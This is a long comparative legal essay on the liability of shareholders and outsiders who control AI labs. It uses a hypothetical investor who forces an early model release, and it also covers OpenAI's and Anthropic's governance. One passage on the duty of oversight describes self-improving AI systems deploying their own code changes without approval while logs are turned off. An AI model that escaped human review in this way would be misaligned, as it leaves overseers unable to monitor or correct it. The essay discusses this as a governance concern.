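South Korea adopted its rule in 1998, after the Asian financial crisis drew attention to the founding families who ran the country's conglomerates, often without sitting on the boards of the companies they directed. Under Article 401-2 of the Commercial Act, a person who uses influence over a company to instruct a director is liable as if he were a director, but only for the business he gave instructions about. The article also covers anyone who conducts business in a director's name, or who is not a director but uses a title that implies authority over the business, such as chairman or president. In 2009 South Korea's Supreme Court held that a parent company can be liable for its instructions, and that a claimant does not have to prove that a person with such a title had any influence beyond the title.

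The article does not specify where the influence must come from, so a supplier's influence could count. It requires an instruction to a director, but this requirement would rarely help Dana, because a Korean company's chief executive is normally one of its directors.

Under Korean competition law, the Fair Trade Commission publishes a yearly list of business groups with assets of at least 5 trillion won (roughly $3.5 billion) and names the head of each, usually the individual who in fact controls the group. The head must give the commission accurate information about relatives and affiliated companies, and can be prosecuted for omissions. The choice of head also determines which companies belong to the group, and therefore which must follow special rules on disclosure, cross-shareholdings and deals that enrich the head's family.

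The commission looks beyond shareholdings and titles when it names a group's head. In 2017 it named Lee Hae-jin as head of Naver, an internet company that now also develops AI models, although he held only a little over 4% of the shares and Naver had asked to be listed without a person as its head. In 2018 it replaced Samsung's bedridden chairman, Lee Kun-hee, with his son Lee Jae-yong, who was by then running the group. But when the commission first listed the online retailer Coupang as a large group in 2021, it named the company itself as head instead of its founder, Bom Kim, an American citizen.

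Being named does not make a person responsible for a group company's decisions, so it would not make Lee Hae-jin liable for releasing an unsafe model. The advantage of naming someone is that the commission decides who is in control in advance and publishes the name, while courts applying Article 401-2 decide after something has gone wrong, often from incomplete records.

### Germany: intent, and acting in the open

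Section 117 of Germany's Stock Corporation Act applies to anyone who intentionally uses influence over a company to make a board member or authorised senior employee act to the detriment of the company or its shareholders. Almost anything can give someone that influence, including a supply contract or a loan. Intent is difficult to prove. A claimant must show that Dana saw the lab might suffer and accepted that, though not that she wanted to hurt it. She could answer that she expected an early launch to make the lab money. A message warning her that a biological incident could ruin the company would badly weaken that answer.

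A parent company can avoid section 117 by signing a *domination agreement*, which lets it give a subsidiary even harmful instructions if they serve the group. In return, it must cover the subsidiary's annual losses. Without such an agreement, a business that controls a stock corporation must compensate it for instructions that disadvantage it. But in 1984 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, held that economic dependence on a lender or supplier does not count as control, although it can reinforce power that comes from shares. SpaceX's leverage over Anthropic would therefore not count as control by itself under these group rules, but Dana's might, because she is also a shareholder.

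Section 117 covers only stock corporations, and most private German companies are GmbHs, a simpler kind of limited company whose shareholders can give its managers binding orders by majority vote. Courts can treat an outsider who runs a GmbH as a *de facto managing director*, with duties that include filing for insolvency on time. In 2005 the Federal Court of Justice explained that such a person must have taken charge of the company partly by dealing with people outside it, though they need not have pushed the appointed managers aside completely. Influencing the managers in private is not enough. Dana, who spoke only to management, almost certainly would not qualify, but someone who negotiated the lab's contracts and dealt with its banks could.

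### Who can sue, and whose harm counts

In all three countries the company can sue, but it may not do so if the controller still has power over it. Shareholders can also sue on the company's behalf. The threshold is lowest in South Korea, where shareholders who have held 0.01% of a listed company for six months can bring its claim. In Germany, shareholders need a court's permission and either 1% of the capital or shares with a nominal value of €100,000.

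The people whom the model injured are in a weaker position, because Germany's Section 117 gives them no claim of their own. But if they have a valid claim against the lab and it cannot pay, they can enforce the lab's claim against Dana as its creditors. They would still have to prove that she intentionally harmed the lab.

In China, Article 191 allows outsiders to sue a director or senior executive who injured them intentionally or through gross negligence. 叶 (2025), in *董事对第三人责任的性质*, reads it as a special tort meant to protect consumers and employees, among others. But the article does not mention controllers, and lawyers disagree about whether victims can sue them. A table by Han Kun (2024) lists third parties among the possible claimants under Articles 180 and 192. The Peking University scholar 蒋 (2025), in *双控人"责任统一性"规则之检视*, thinks the statute mostly confines an actual controller's liability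 to claims inside the company, and criticises it for that. The wording supports 蒋's reading, because Article 180 extends to controllers only the duties of loyalty and diligence, which are owed to the company. The judgment against Zhao suggests some courts may be willing to go further.

South Korea's rule is the most useful to victims. Korean directors are liable to third parties if they neglect their duties deliberately or through gross negligence, and Article 401-2 expressly extends that liability to the person who instructed them. Creditors and investors are the usual claimants, but the wording doesn't exclude someone injured by an AI model. Victims could sue Dana directly, without proving that the lab lost money. They would have to show that releasing the model before the biological tests were finished was a grossly negligent breach of a director's duties, and that the early release caused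 their injuries.

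## When does American company law impose duties on a controller?

Delaware has no rule like South Korea's, and no concept of a shadow director. Under section 141(a) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, the board manages the company or directs those who do, and an outsider doesn't become a director merely because the board obeys her. Judges have instead imposed fiduciary duties on *controlling stockholders*, who owe them to the company and its other shareholders. Under the courts' test, as summarized by the law firm Troutman (2021), a shareholder is a controller if it owns more than half the stock, or if it owns less but exercises "actual control" over the company or over the specific transaction in dispute.

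Unlike a British claimant, a claimant who relies on control of one transaction does not have to prove that the board habitually obeyed the defendant. But the defendant nearly always needs to hold some stock, usually a lot.

### Actual control

In *Kahn v. Lynch* (1994), the Delaware Supreme Court held that the French company Alcatel was a controlling stockholder of Lynch Communication Systems, an American equipment maker, although it owned only 43.3% of the stock. An Alcatel representative had told Lynch's independent directors that they had to do what Alcatel said because of the size of its stake, and they gave way.

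When a shareholder has a smaller stake, whether a court treats them as a controller has depended on the judge's method. Travis Laster, a judge on the Court of Chancery, Delaware's main court for company disputes, describes two schools in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What History Tells Us About Non-Majority Control* (2026). Functional judges ask who controls the company's conduct, and they count contracts, personal ties and past deference as well as votes. Formal judges ask who controls the board, give little weight to anything but stock, and treat a stake of about 35% as the practical minimum. Laster argues that the functional approach is much older. In 1938, a Delaware judge found that Charles Guth controlled the confectionery company Loft with about 11% of its stock.

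But Guth was also Loft's president and chairman. Many of the people Delaware judges have found to control a company while owning only a small stake in it also held its top jobs, so the precedents are weaker against someone like Dana, who had no such job.

Elon Musk was in Guth's position when Tesla granted him a pay award in 2018, initially valued at about $56 billion (O'Connell 2025, *Current Month (December 2025)*). He had 21.9% of the votes and was chief executive. In 2024 Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick held that he had controlled the company at least for the purposes of the award, and she cancelled it. She based the finding of control on his stake, his dominance as chief executive, his close ties to the directors who were supposed to bargain with him, and his influence over the timing and terms.

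Bell, Kristy and Grasso report in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery's Rescission* that the Delaware Supreme Court restored Musk's Tesla pay package in December 2025 and awarded $1 in nominal damages to the shareholder who had sued. The court held only that cancellation was the wrong remedy. Its justices had "varying views on the liability determination", so the ruling did not settle whether Musk was a controller, although Laster cites it as having upheld McCormick on liability.

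Larry Ellison, Oracle's founder, won his case despite having a larger stake. In 2016 Oracle bought NetSuite, a software company in which Ellison owned about 40%, and Oracle shareholders sued him, claiming he had made Oracle overpay. *SB 21's § 144 and Controlling Stockholders* (Mirvis 2025) puts his share of Oracle's votes at 28.8%. But he had stayed out of the negotiations, and a committee of independent directors had bargained for Oracle with the power to reject the deal. The trial judge found that he controlled neither Oracle nor the purchase, and the Delaware Supreme Court agreed in January 2025.

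The Tesla and Oracle cases suggest that what a large shareholder does in the disputed transaction can matter more than a few percentage points of voting power. That would count against Dana, who intervened directly in the release. But Pollman and Will (2025) argue that Delaware should drop control over a single transaction as a separate concept, which they trace through a chain of Chancery decisions that cited one another.

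### Control with little or no stock

The investment firm KKR owned less than 1% of KKR Financial, but one of its affiliates ran that company's daily operations under a contract. When KKR bought the company, other shareholders argued that KKR had controlled both sides of the deal. Delaware's Court of Chancery rejected this argument in 2014 because KKR did not control the board, whose members could freely refuse the merger, and the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the decision in 2015. By that reasoning, an outsider could run all of a lab's computing without becoming its controller.

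In *Basho* (2018), by contrast, Laster held after a trial that the venture investor Georgetown had controlled a financing of Basho Technologies, a database company, and had breached its duties. Georgetown held preferred stock that let it veto new financing. It blocked the alternatives and undermined talks with other investors until Basho, almost out of cash, had to accept Georgetown's own harsh terms. Laster explained that using a contractual veto does not ordinarily make an investor a controller, but a court can consider it alongside other sources of power, including the leverage of a key customer or supplier.

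This is more generous to claimants than the Australian decision in *Buzzle*, and it offers the best American argument that supplying computing power can amount to control. If a supplier used its contract to close off a lab's other options and then dictated a release, a claimant could compare the supplier to Georgetown. But Georgetown also owned stock, and a supplier that owned none would be harder to sue on this theory. In *A Course Correction for Controlling Shareholder Transactions*, Bainbridge criticized the functional trend, warning that its logical extreme could make someone a controller without owning any stock.

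A third line of cases applies when one entity manages another. In *USACafes* (1991), a company managed a restaurant partnership as its general partner. Investors alleged that the company's directors had taken side payments to sell the partnership's assets cheaply. Chancellor William Allen held that the directors themselves owed the partnership at least a duty not to use their control of its property to benefit themselves at its expense. In Britain, Michael Holland escaped liability with a broadly similar structure.

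Judges have extended *USACafes* to limited liability companies that another entity manages. OpenAI's commercial arm had roughly this form before its 2025 conversion. But the doctrine mostly applies to people who enrich themselves, and it probably would not cover someone who carelessly released a dangerous model through such a structure.

### What a controller owes

Most of these disputes are about money that a controller took from a company. If a controller stands on both sides of a deal, a Delaware judge traditionally asks whether the deal was entirely fair, in both price and process. The controller normally has to prove that it was. A decision to release a model doesn't fit this pattern unless the controller gets something from it that other shareholders don't.

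*In re Sears Hometown* (2024) is closer to a safety dispute because the controller disagreed with the board about what the company should do. Eddie Lampert controlled a majority of the votes in Sears Hometown, a retailer. A committee of directors planned to liquidate the company's larger division, but Lampert thought the liquidation would destroy value. He used his votes to change the bylaws to make liquidation harder, and he removed two directors.

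Laster held that controllers can generally vote as they please, and have no duty to support a change or to sell their shares. But a controller who uses votes to change the status quo must not harm the company or its minority shareholders intentionally or through gross negligence. Lampert met this standard because he had studied the plan and acted in good faith. He still had to pay damages for a later buyout, whose price Laster found unfair.

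Suppose a majority shareholder replaced a lab's directors for wanting another month of testing. Under *Sears Hometown*, she would have a reasonable defence if she had read the safety team's findings and honestly disagreed with them. If she had refused to read the findings, a claimant could argue gross negligence. In either case, the court would consider harm to the lab and its shareholders, not to the public.

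### Senate Bill 21

In March 2025 Delaware's legislature passed Senate Bill 21, which replaced much of this flexibility with a definition of a controller. Musk had moved Tesla to Texas after losing in McCormick's court and had urged other companies to leave Delaware. *Influence Without Control* (Bishop, Grace and Nili, 2026) describes the bill as an attempt to keep companies in the state and to give investors a clear rule in advance.

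Under section 144(e)(2), a person is a controlling stockholder only if, together with affiliates and associates, the person:

- owns or controls a majority of the votes in the election of directors, or of those directors who hold most of the board's voting power;
- has a right, by contract or otherwise, to have nominees of its choice elected as a majority of the board; or
- has power equivalent to a majority owner's, through at least one third of the votes *and* the power to exercise managerial authority over the business.

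Several shareholders can also form a "control group" if they have an agreement, arrangement or understanding that together makes them a controlling stockholder.

The definition covers some parties that hold no post in a lab. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and the OpenAI Foundation both appear to qualify, because each chooses most of a lab's board. Founder LLC may also be a controller of Anthropic because it holds a majority of the ordinary votes, although those votes do not decide most of the board seats. At Alphabet, Larry Page and Sergey Brin each had roughly a quarter of the votes in 2025. Neither would qualify alone, and they would qualify together only if they had at least an understanding about using their power. Both owe Alphabet duties anyway because they are directors.

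Contracts can give an investor great power without making her a controlling stockholder. Since 2024, section 122(18) has let a Delaware company promise a shareholder that it will not take certain actions without her approval. *Contract Rights and Control* (2025) criticizes the new definition of controlling stockholder for being based only on power to elect the board, even though these agreements can displace the board altogether. An investor with 10% of a lab and a contractual veto over every release would not meet the definition, even though she would decide when the lab's models came out.

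Even for people who do qualify as controlling stockholders, the bill rules out monetary damages for breach of the duty of care (section 144(d)(5)). Damages remain available for disloyalty, bad faith, intentional misconduct, knowing violations of law and improper personal benefits. A majority owner whose gross negligence led a lab to release an unsafe model could breach the duty described in *Sears Hometown* without owing damages. A judge could still reverse her vote or order her to stop, but that helps only if somebody sues before the release.

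The bill's best-known provisions are its safe harbours for deals that benefit a controller. Approval by an informed committee of disinterested directors, or by a vote of disinterested shareholders, now protects most such deals from damages and court orders. A controller who takes the company private needs both approvals for this protection. A deal without the required approval must be fair.

### Does the definition apply everywhere?

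Shareholders soon challenged the bill. In *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group*, a shareholder alleged that Clearway Energy had overpaid its majority owner for an asset linked to an Idaho wind project. He argued that the legislature had unlawfully taken power from the Court of Chancery and wiped out claims that had already arisen, according to *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions* by Ahmad, Bookout and colleagues. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected both arguments on February 27, 2026. It reasoned that the Court of Chancery could still hear claims for breach of fiduciary duty and that shareholders had no right to keep the old standard of review. The bill therefore covers past conduct too, except in lawsuits pending or completed by February 17, 2025.

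The court in *Rutledge* did not have to decide whether someone outside the definition can still be a controller under the older test. Kahan and Rock (2025), in *What Newly Amended DGCL §144 Says (and Does Not Say)*, argue that they can. Because the definition begins "For purposes of this section" and the section creates safe harbours, they think a person who falls short of the definition cannot use the safe harbours and remains subject to the old law. Their example is almost exactly an informal controller: a founder who has left office, owns 28% of the company, and still effectively controls it through his relationships with its directors and managers.

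Mirvis, a lawyer at Wachtell Lipton, replied that under section 144(d)(4), "no person" shall be deemed a controlling stockholder without meeting the definition. According to the bill's official synopsis, other stockholders owe no fiduciary duties. He also thinks Kahan and Rock's reading has an odd result, because a controller with 28% would face stricter rules than one with 40%. Kahan and Rock answer that the smaller owner may be more dangerous, because she keeps all of any private benefit but bears only a small part of the company's losses.

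Later rulings favour Mirvis. Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Statutory Safe Harbor* (2026) notes that the court in *Rutledge* described the bill as redirecting how judges develop the concept of control, without suggesting that this was true only inside the safe harbours. Foley & Lardner's *Guilbeau v. Footprint Int'l Holdco, Inc* (2026) reports that in that case, in May 2026, Laster referred to "a hard one-third floor below which control is precluded by statute". His remark did not decide the case, which was old enough for the previous law to apply, but he is a prominent defender of the functional approach and had little reason to overstate the change. A month later, Vice Chancellor Lori Will applied another part of section 144, on directors' independence, outside the safe harbours. *Delaware Court of Chancery Interprets New Section 144* (Simmerman, Sorrels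 and colleagues, 2026) takes her ruling as a sign that judges will give the amendments full effect.

The Delaware Supreme Court could still adopt Kahan and Rock's reading, but a claimant should not count on it. If it doesn't, Delaware's test will be unusually narrow by American standards. Laster's *How to Evaluate Non-Majority Control* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) surveys federal and state statutes that use control for similar purposes, including securities, banking and insurance laws. None of them treats one third as a minimum.

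### Nevada and Texas

A company's internal duties come from the law of the state where it is registered, wherever its offices are, so a lab can choose its rules by moving its registration.

Nevada's duties are the narrowest of the three. Under its 2025 amendments, a controlling stockholder is one whose votes can elect at least a majority of the board. Her only fiduciary duty is not to use undue influence to make a director or officer breach their own duties, and it applies only if she gains a material benefit at the other shareholders' expense. A majority owner who ordered the release of an untested model would not breach this duty if all the shareholders profited equally.

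Texas has no comparable definition, and its courts have been reluctant to hold that controlling shareholders owe a general duty to minority shareholders. In *Ritchie v. Rupe* (2014), the Texas Supreme Court refused to create a general claim for oppression of minority shareholders. The state's 2025 reforms mainly protect directors and officers. A claimant suing the directors or officers of a listed company must now overcome a presumption that they acted properly, and must prove fraud, intentional misconduct, an act beyond the company's powers or a knowing violation of law. A listed company can also require shareholders to hold a minimum stake, set at up to 3% of its stock, before they sue on its behalf, and Tesla adopted the full 3% almost immediately.

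Texas law governs SpaceX, the parent of SpaceXAI. Musk founded xAI as a Nevada company, and Nevada law still applies to any old xAI companies that SpaceX has kept registered there. Musk owes duties to SpaceX as a director and chief executive, whether or not Texas recognizes duties for controllers. The 2025 reforms make those duties harder to enforce.

### Dana at 20%

If Dana's lab were a Delaware company, a judge who took a functional approach might once have found that she controlled the release. Courts had occasionally accepted that a 20% holder could have control, and such a judge would also have counted her computing contract and management's deference to her.

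*Guilbeau* shows how uncertain this was even under the old law. Cleveland Avenue, an investment firm, held 26.4% of Footprint, which makes biodegradable food packaging, and early investors accused it of forcing through a financing that nearly wiped out their stakes. Foley & Lardner recount Laster's arithmetic: if about 80% of shareholders vote, a holder of 26.4% needs support from only 27% of the others to win. By similar arithmetic, Dana would need about a third. But Footprint had other large shareholders, and Cleveland Avenue could name only one of Footprint's ten directors. Laster dismissed the claim that Cleveland Avenue was a controller. He also found the allegations about its leverage as a customer or supplier too general, whereas a claimant could cite Dana's contract, which is more specific.

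Under Senate Bill 21, Dana almost certainly isn't a controlling stockholder, even if management obeys her completely, because she has only 20% of the votes and no right to choose most of the board. She would qualify only as part of a control group, for example if she had an understanding with a holder of another 15% and together they had a majority owner's power over the lab. If Kahan and Rock are right, the old test would still apply to her. She might then be worse off than a larger shareholder, because the limit on damages protects only controllers who meet the definition.

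A claimant would therefore probably turn to *aiding and abetting*, which makes an outsider liable for knowingly participating in someone else's breach of fiduciary duty, even if the outsider owns no stock. Musk, for instance, accused Microsoft of aiding a breach at OpenAI. Section 144(d)(6) preserves these claims when directors commit the breach, and Mirvis cites them as a reason Delaware does not need to treat small shareholders as controllers.

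The claimant must first prove that the lab's directors or officers breached a duty by releasing the model, which is difficult if they can defend the release as a business judgment or if their duty to oversee risk did not cover it. The claimant must then prove that Dana knowingly helped them, which the Delaware Supreme Court has recently made much harder. In *Mindbody* (December 2024), it cleared the investment firm Vista, which had bought a software company and failed to correct that company's misleading disclosures to its shareholders. Vista's passive awareness was not enough, because an aider must give substantial assistance. In *Columbia Pipeline* (June 2025), the court reversed a roughly $400 million judgment against a buyer that had taken advantage of executives eager to sell and retire. The buyer could be liable only if it actually knew that the executives were breaching their duties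 and that its own part in the breach was wrongful.

Dana told management to release the model, so she was not passive. Her best defence is that she didn't know management would breach its duties by agreeing. She knew that the biological tests were unfinished, but she could say that she trusted the executives to refuse if the risk was too great. That defence would be badly damaged if they had warned her by email that the release would break the law, or that they were hiding the missing tests from the board. Evidence that she had offered the chief executive a personal benefit in return would also badly damage it. A threat to suspend her contract would be more ambiguous, because Delaware law gives commercial parties a lot of room to bargain hard.

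Fund investors are easier to hold liable when they have a representative on the board. In *Guilbeau*, the court let the aiding claims against the funds proceed even though it rejected the claim that Cleveland Avenue was a controller. Troutman (2026) explains that a court can attribute a director's knowledge to the fund that appointed him. Dana has no such director, so the claimant would have to prove what Dana herself knew.

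If the claimant succeeded, Dana might have to pay damages even though the directors did not. Most Delaware companies' charters protect directors from damages for carelessness, but the Delaware Supreme Court held in *RBC Capital Markets v. Jervis* (2015) that this protection does not extend to an outsider who knowingly helped them breach their duty of care. The court upheld a judgment of about $76 million against an investment bank that had misled a client's board during a sale.

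## Do these duties cover safety, and who can enforce them?

Even if a court found that Dana controlled the lab, or that she knowingly helped its executives breach their duties, she would be liable mainly for harm to the lab. A release that endangers the public but makes the lab money may therefore not breach any duty. If it does, the people it injures usually still could not sue for the breach, except under rules like South Korea's.

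Suppose a release would earn a lab $5 billion but carries a 1% chance of a disaster that costs the public $1 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion, twice the gain. But a company can't lose more than it owns. If the lab is worth $300 billion, its expected loss is at most $3 billion, so its shareholders can expect to gain about $2 billion from the release. Directors who studied these figures and went ahead could defend the release as a reasonable business decision.

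But in Delaware, directors who knowingly make their company break the law are disloyal to it, even if breaking the law is profitable. Vice Chancellor Leo Strine said so in 2011 in a case about Massey Energy, a coal company with a long record of safety violations, after an explosion in one of its mines killed 29 people. So once a legislature passes a safety law, directors' duties to the company include obeying it.

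### The duty of oversight

Delaware's duty of oversight addresses directors who don't know what is going on in their company. This is more common than directors ordering the company to break the law, which they seldom do. The duty dates from *Caremark* (1996), which concerned a health-care company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. Chancellor William Allen reasoned that directors must try in good faith to make sure information about such problems reaches them.

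Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine*, a 2026 post about self-improving AI, describes the two kinds of failure that the Delaware Supreme Court recognized in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors can be liable if they utterly fail to set up a system for reporting risks to the board, or if they have one but consciously ignore its warnings (red flags). Either way, the claimant must show not just carelessness but bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job. Because bad faith is a breach of loyalty, charter provisions that protect directors from damages for carelessness do not apply.

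Claims of this kind nearly always failed until *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Managers had received reports of listeria for years, but the board had no committee on food safety and no regular process for discussing it. The Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder's claim proceed because food safety was "mission critical" to a company that made only ice cream.

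In 2021 a Delaware judge applied the same reasoning to Boeing after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, and it treated the first crash largely as a public relations problem. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to Boeing. The victims' families had to bring separate lawsuits against the company.

*McDonald's* (2023) extended the duty to officers. Shareholders accused the company's head of human resources of ignoring widespread sexual harassment. Vice Chancellor Laster held that officers must watch for trouble within their areas of responsibility and report red flags to the board. At an AI lab, a head of safety who knew that the biological tests were unfinished and did not tell the board could breach this duty.

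A shareholder bringing such a claim has to plead specific facts showing bad faith, usually before seeing the defendants' emails. Shareholders can inspect some company records first, but Senate Bill 21, the 2025 law that narrowed Delaware's definition of a controller, also limited most inspections to formal documents such as board minutes. At Blue Bell, minutes that barely mentioned food safety were evidence against the directors. Similar minutes could help show that Dana's lab neglected its biological tests, but they would not reveal the instructions she gave management in private.

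### Does oversight cover AI safety?

Delaware judges have been reluctant to apply the duty to ordinary business risks. Hackers broke into SolarWinds' software updates in 2020 and used them to reach thousands of its customers, including federal agencies. Shareholders sued the directors for neglecting cybersecurity, but the courts dismissed the case because the complaint did not allege facts showing bad faith. Stanford Law School concludes that claimants do better presenting a danger as a matter of safety or legal compliance than as a business risk.

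California's SB 53 makes that easier at the largest labs, because it requires them to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. If a board knew that its lab was ignoring the plan, a claimant could compare that board to Boeing's instead of SolarWinds'. But a missed report to the state would not by itself prove that the directors acted in bad faith.

Lawsuits by injured users could have a similar effect. The Hamburg slides, *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law*, cite a Los Angeles jury that found Meta and YouTube liable in March 2026 for addictive designs that harmed a teenager, and argue that such verdicts make product safety a legal risk that directors cannot dismiss as ordinary business risk. This argument is plausible for harms that have already produced verdicts, but less useful for a biological attack that has never happened.

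The Stanford post applies *Caremark* to AI systems that make lasting changes to how they improve themselves, get better at making those changes with each round, and face little human review. Engineers may turn off permanent logs to gain speed, or let a model deploy its own code changes without approval. Directors would then have no reliable way to learn how the system had changed. The post argues that because the company chose this design, often to save money, the lack of oversight is deliberate and can support a finding of bad faith.

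The argument could soon matter at the leading labs. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic makes recursive self-improvement central to its business plan in its share-sale filing and warns that it will lose to rivals without it. A judge could easily call that mission-critical. But no court has yet applied the duty to self-improving AI, and the post concedes that poor governance alone is not bad faith. The best evidence of bad faith would be a written warning that a design would make the system impossible to monitor, followed by a decision to use that design anyway. Executives therefore have a reason not to put warnings in writing, although a board that never arranged to receive warnings could still be liable for having no reporting system.

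No court appears to have extended the duty of oversight to controlling stockholders. Officers owe it because they run parts of the company and are well placed to notice problems, whereas a shareholder has no such role. Under *Sears Hometown*, even a majority owner may stay passive. A claimant could argue that an outsider who takes control of a lab's release decisions also takes on a duty to monitor their risks, but a court would have to make new law to accept this.

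The duty is more useful against Dana indirectly, because violating it could be the breach that an aiding and abetting claim requires. If the chief executive hid the unfinished biological tests from the board, the question would be whether Dana knew about the concealment. The lab would still have to show that it lost money.

### The public benefit corporation

Directors of a public benefit corporation must consider the people its conduct affects, but in Delaware those people cannot enforce this requirement. Under section 365(b) of the *General Corporation Law*, directors owe them no duty on account of their interest in the public benefit. Only stockholders can sue over how directors balance the competing interests.

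A stockholder who sues over this duty will rarely win. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, explain that a director satisfies the duty with any informed and disinterested decision, unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" it. The statute doesn't set weights for the interests directors must balance, and no Delaware court has given guidance on whether they could, for example, count profit for 20% and the two other interests for 40% each. Fried and Reiter worry about what this freedom means for investors, but it also lets directors give safety very little weight. Directors with no conflict of interest will normally owe no damages even if they fail the test, though a court could still order them to change course.

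Anthropic's share sale has made it much cheaper to bring such a case. At an unlisted company, the stockholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares, which would have been $7.6 billion of stock at the $380 billion valuation Anthropic reached in February 2026. At a listed company, $2 million of stock is enough, so a safety campaign group could buy shares and challenge decisions made after that, though the court would still apply the same lenient test.

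Public benefit corporation status protects cautious directors better than it punishes reckless ones. If Dana's lab had this status, its directors could delay the release for another month of testing, lose money as a result, and have a very strong defence if shareholders sued. The directors could not claim that the law had forced them to put her profits first. But a company can give up the status. According to the Hamburg slides, xAI was a public benefit corporation for only about a year before it became an ordinary company.

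### What OpenAI promised the attorneys general

OpenAI's charter removes the balancing for decisions about safety and security. On these, directors must consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not stockholders' financial interests. The charter also protects directors from liability for obeying this rule. Fried and Reiter believe that the attorneys general of Delaware and California insisted on the rule.

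The two officials had that power because OpenAI began as a charity. Charities have no shareholders to sue their directors, so state attorneys general supervise them. Delaware's attorney general has authority over OpenAI's nonprofit because the nonprofit is incorporated there, and California's has authority because the nonprofit has significant operations there. OpenAI had planned to end the nonprofit's control and leave it as a large shareholder, but abandoned that plan in May 2025 after talks with both offices. In October, both attorneys general agreed, with conditions, not to object to a different restructuring.

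Under those conditions, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, keeps its power to appoint the commercial company's directors and must use it to further the mission. Most of those directors must be independent of management. The Foundation must also keep its Safety and Security Committee, and the committee's chair must be a Foundation director who is not on the commercial company's board. The committee oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models. It can require extra precautions or stop a release, even if the model falls within the company's own risk thresholds.

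The committee therefore has formal power to stop a dangerous model before it harms anyone, which none of the duties discussed so far provides. If Microsoft or a chip supplier pressed OpenAI to release a model early, the committee could refuse, and no investor could easily sue it for the lost profit. But the conditions bind OpenAI and the Foundation, not the outsider applying the pressure.

These duties also depend on the attorneys general for enforcement. Fried and Reiter think the two offices can intervene if the committee neglects its job or the Foundation keeps directors who ignore the mission, but doubt that they have the will, staff or political strength to do so effectively. Outsiders can't easily judge how the committee uses its powers, and in April 2026 all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the commercial company's board. The Foundation's stake in the company gives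 its directors another reason to favour growth, because higher profits leave the Foundation more money to give away.

### Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's charitable purpose himself. He had helped found the nonprofit in 2015, gave it $38 million, and left its board in 2018 after the other founders refused to give him control. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, Sam Altman and its president, Greg Brockman. The claims against them that reached the jury were unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust, meaning that they had used charitable gifts for a purpose he had not agreed to. He accused Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion between 2019 and 2023, of aiding and abetting the breach.

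Musk's right to sue was in dispute from the start. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, had dismissed some earlier claims because he could not seek remedies on the nonprofit's behalf, as OpenAI (2026) pointed out in a filing shortly before the trial. In its motion to end the case early, OpenAI (2025) argued that he also lacked standing to bring the charitable trust claim, and that no such trust existed. Its lawyers told the jury that his donations had come without conditions.

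Musk, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified at the three-week trial in Oakland, California. Musk told the jurors that the case was simple because "it's not OK to steal a charity", according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He wanted Altman and Brockman removed, the commercial company dismantled, and up to $150 billion paid to the nonprofit, as Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported.

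On May 18, 2026, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late, because he had known about the conduct he complained of for more than the three years the law allowed. Their verdict was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it at once and dismissed the case. The jurors stopped at the first question on the verdict form, so they never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose (Daily Journal, *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, 2026).

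The court dismissed the claim against Microsoft along with the others, without deciding whether Microsoft had aided a breach. The claim might have tested whether a major investor and supplier can be liable for helping a lab abandon a safety mission, and the trial had produced relevant evidence, including texts about who should sit on OpenAI's board.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Gonzalez Rogers suggested he would struggle, because the timing was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer. No ruling on an appeal had been reported by early December. If Musk wins an appeal, the likely result is another trial.

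### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic did not begin as a charity, so no attorney general supervises its mission in this way. It relies instead on the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects four of its seven directors. The trustees of an ordinary trust owe duties to its beneficiaries, who can sue to enforce them. Anthropic's is a *purpose trust*, which has a purpose instead of beneficiaries. Its trustees must promote the same balance that Anthropic's directors have to strike.

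The public cannot sue the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust's legal designers, quoted in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, wrote that the company can enforce the trust, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. The trust is supposed to restrain both the company and its stockholders. A stockholder who thought the trustees too cautious might well sue, but anyone who thought them too lax would first have to become a large stockholder or join with others who were.

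According to the same critique, Anthropic has never shown that the trust could do anything its stockholders opposed. A supermajority of stockholders can override the trust without the trustees' consent, though the designers said the required majority would grow as the technology became more powerful. Anthropic has not published the trust agreement, so outsiders cannot check the threshold or what the trustees must do when safety and profit conflict.

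The trust's majority on the board has also been fragile. loops found that one of the trust's four seats was empty in early October 2026, before the share sale. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by stockholders, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had the right to break a tie. Mowshowitz says the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

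### Who watches the guardians?

Most critics of these arrangements expect the people guarding a lab's mission to do too little. *Developments — Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey in the Harvard Law Review, suggests that OpenAI may already have drifted substantially from its original commitments, because Microsoft and the staff could restore Altman after the board dismissed him. Fried and Reiter agree that guardians may do too little but argue that they may also do too much. They call OpenAI's guardians "agents without principals" because no outsider can replace them and nobody can write a contract that rewards them for benefiting humanity.

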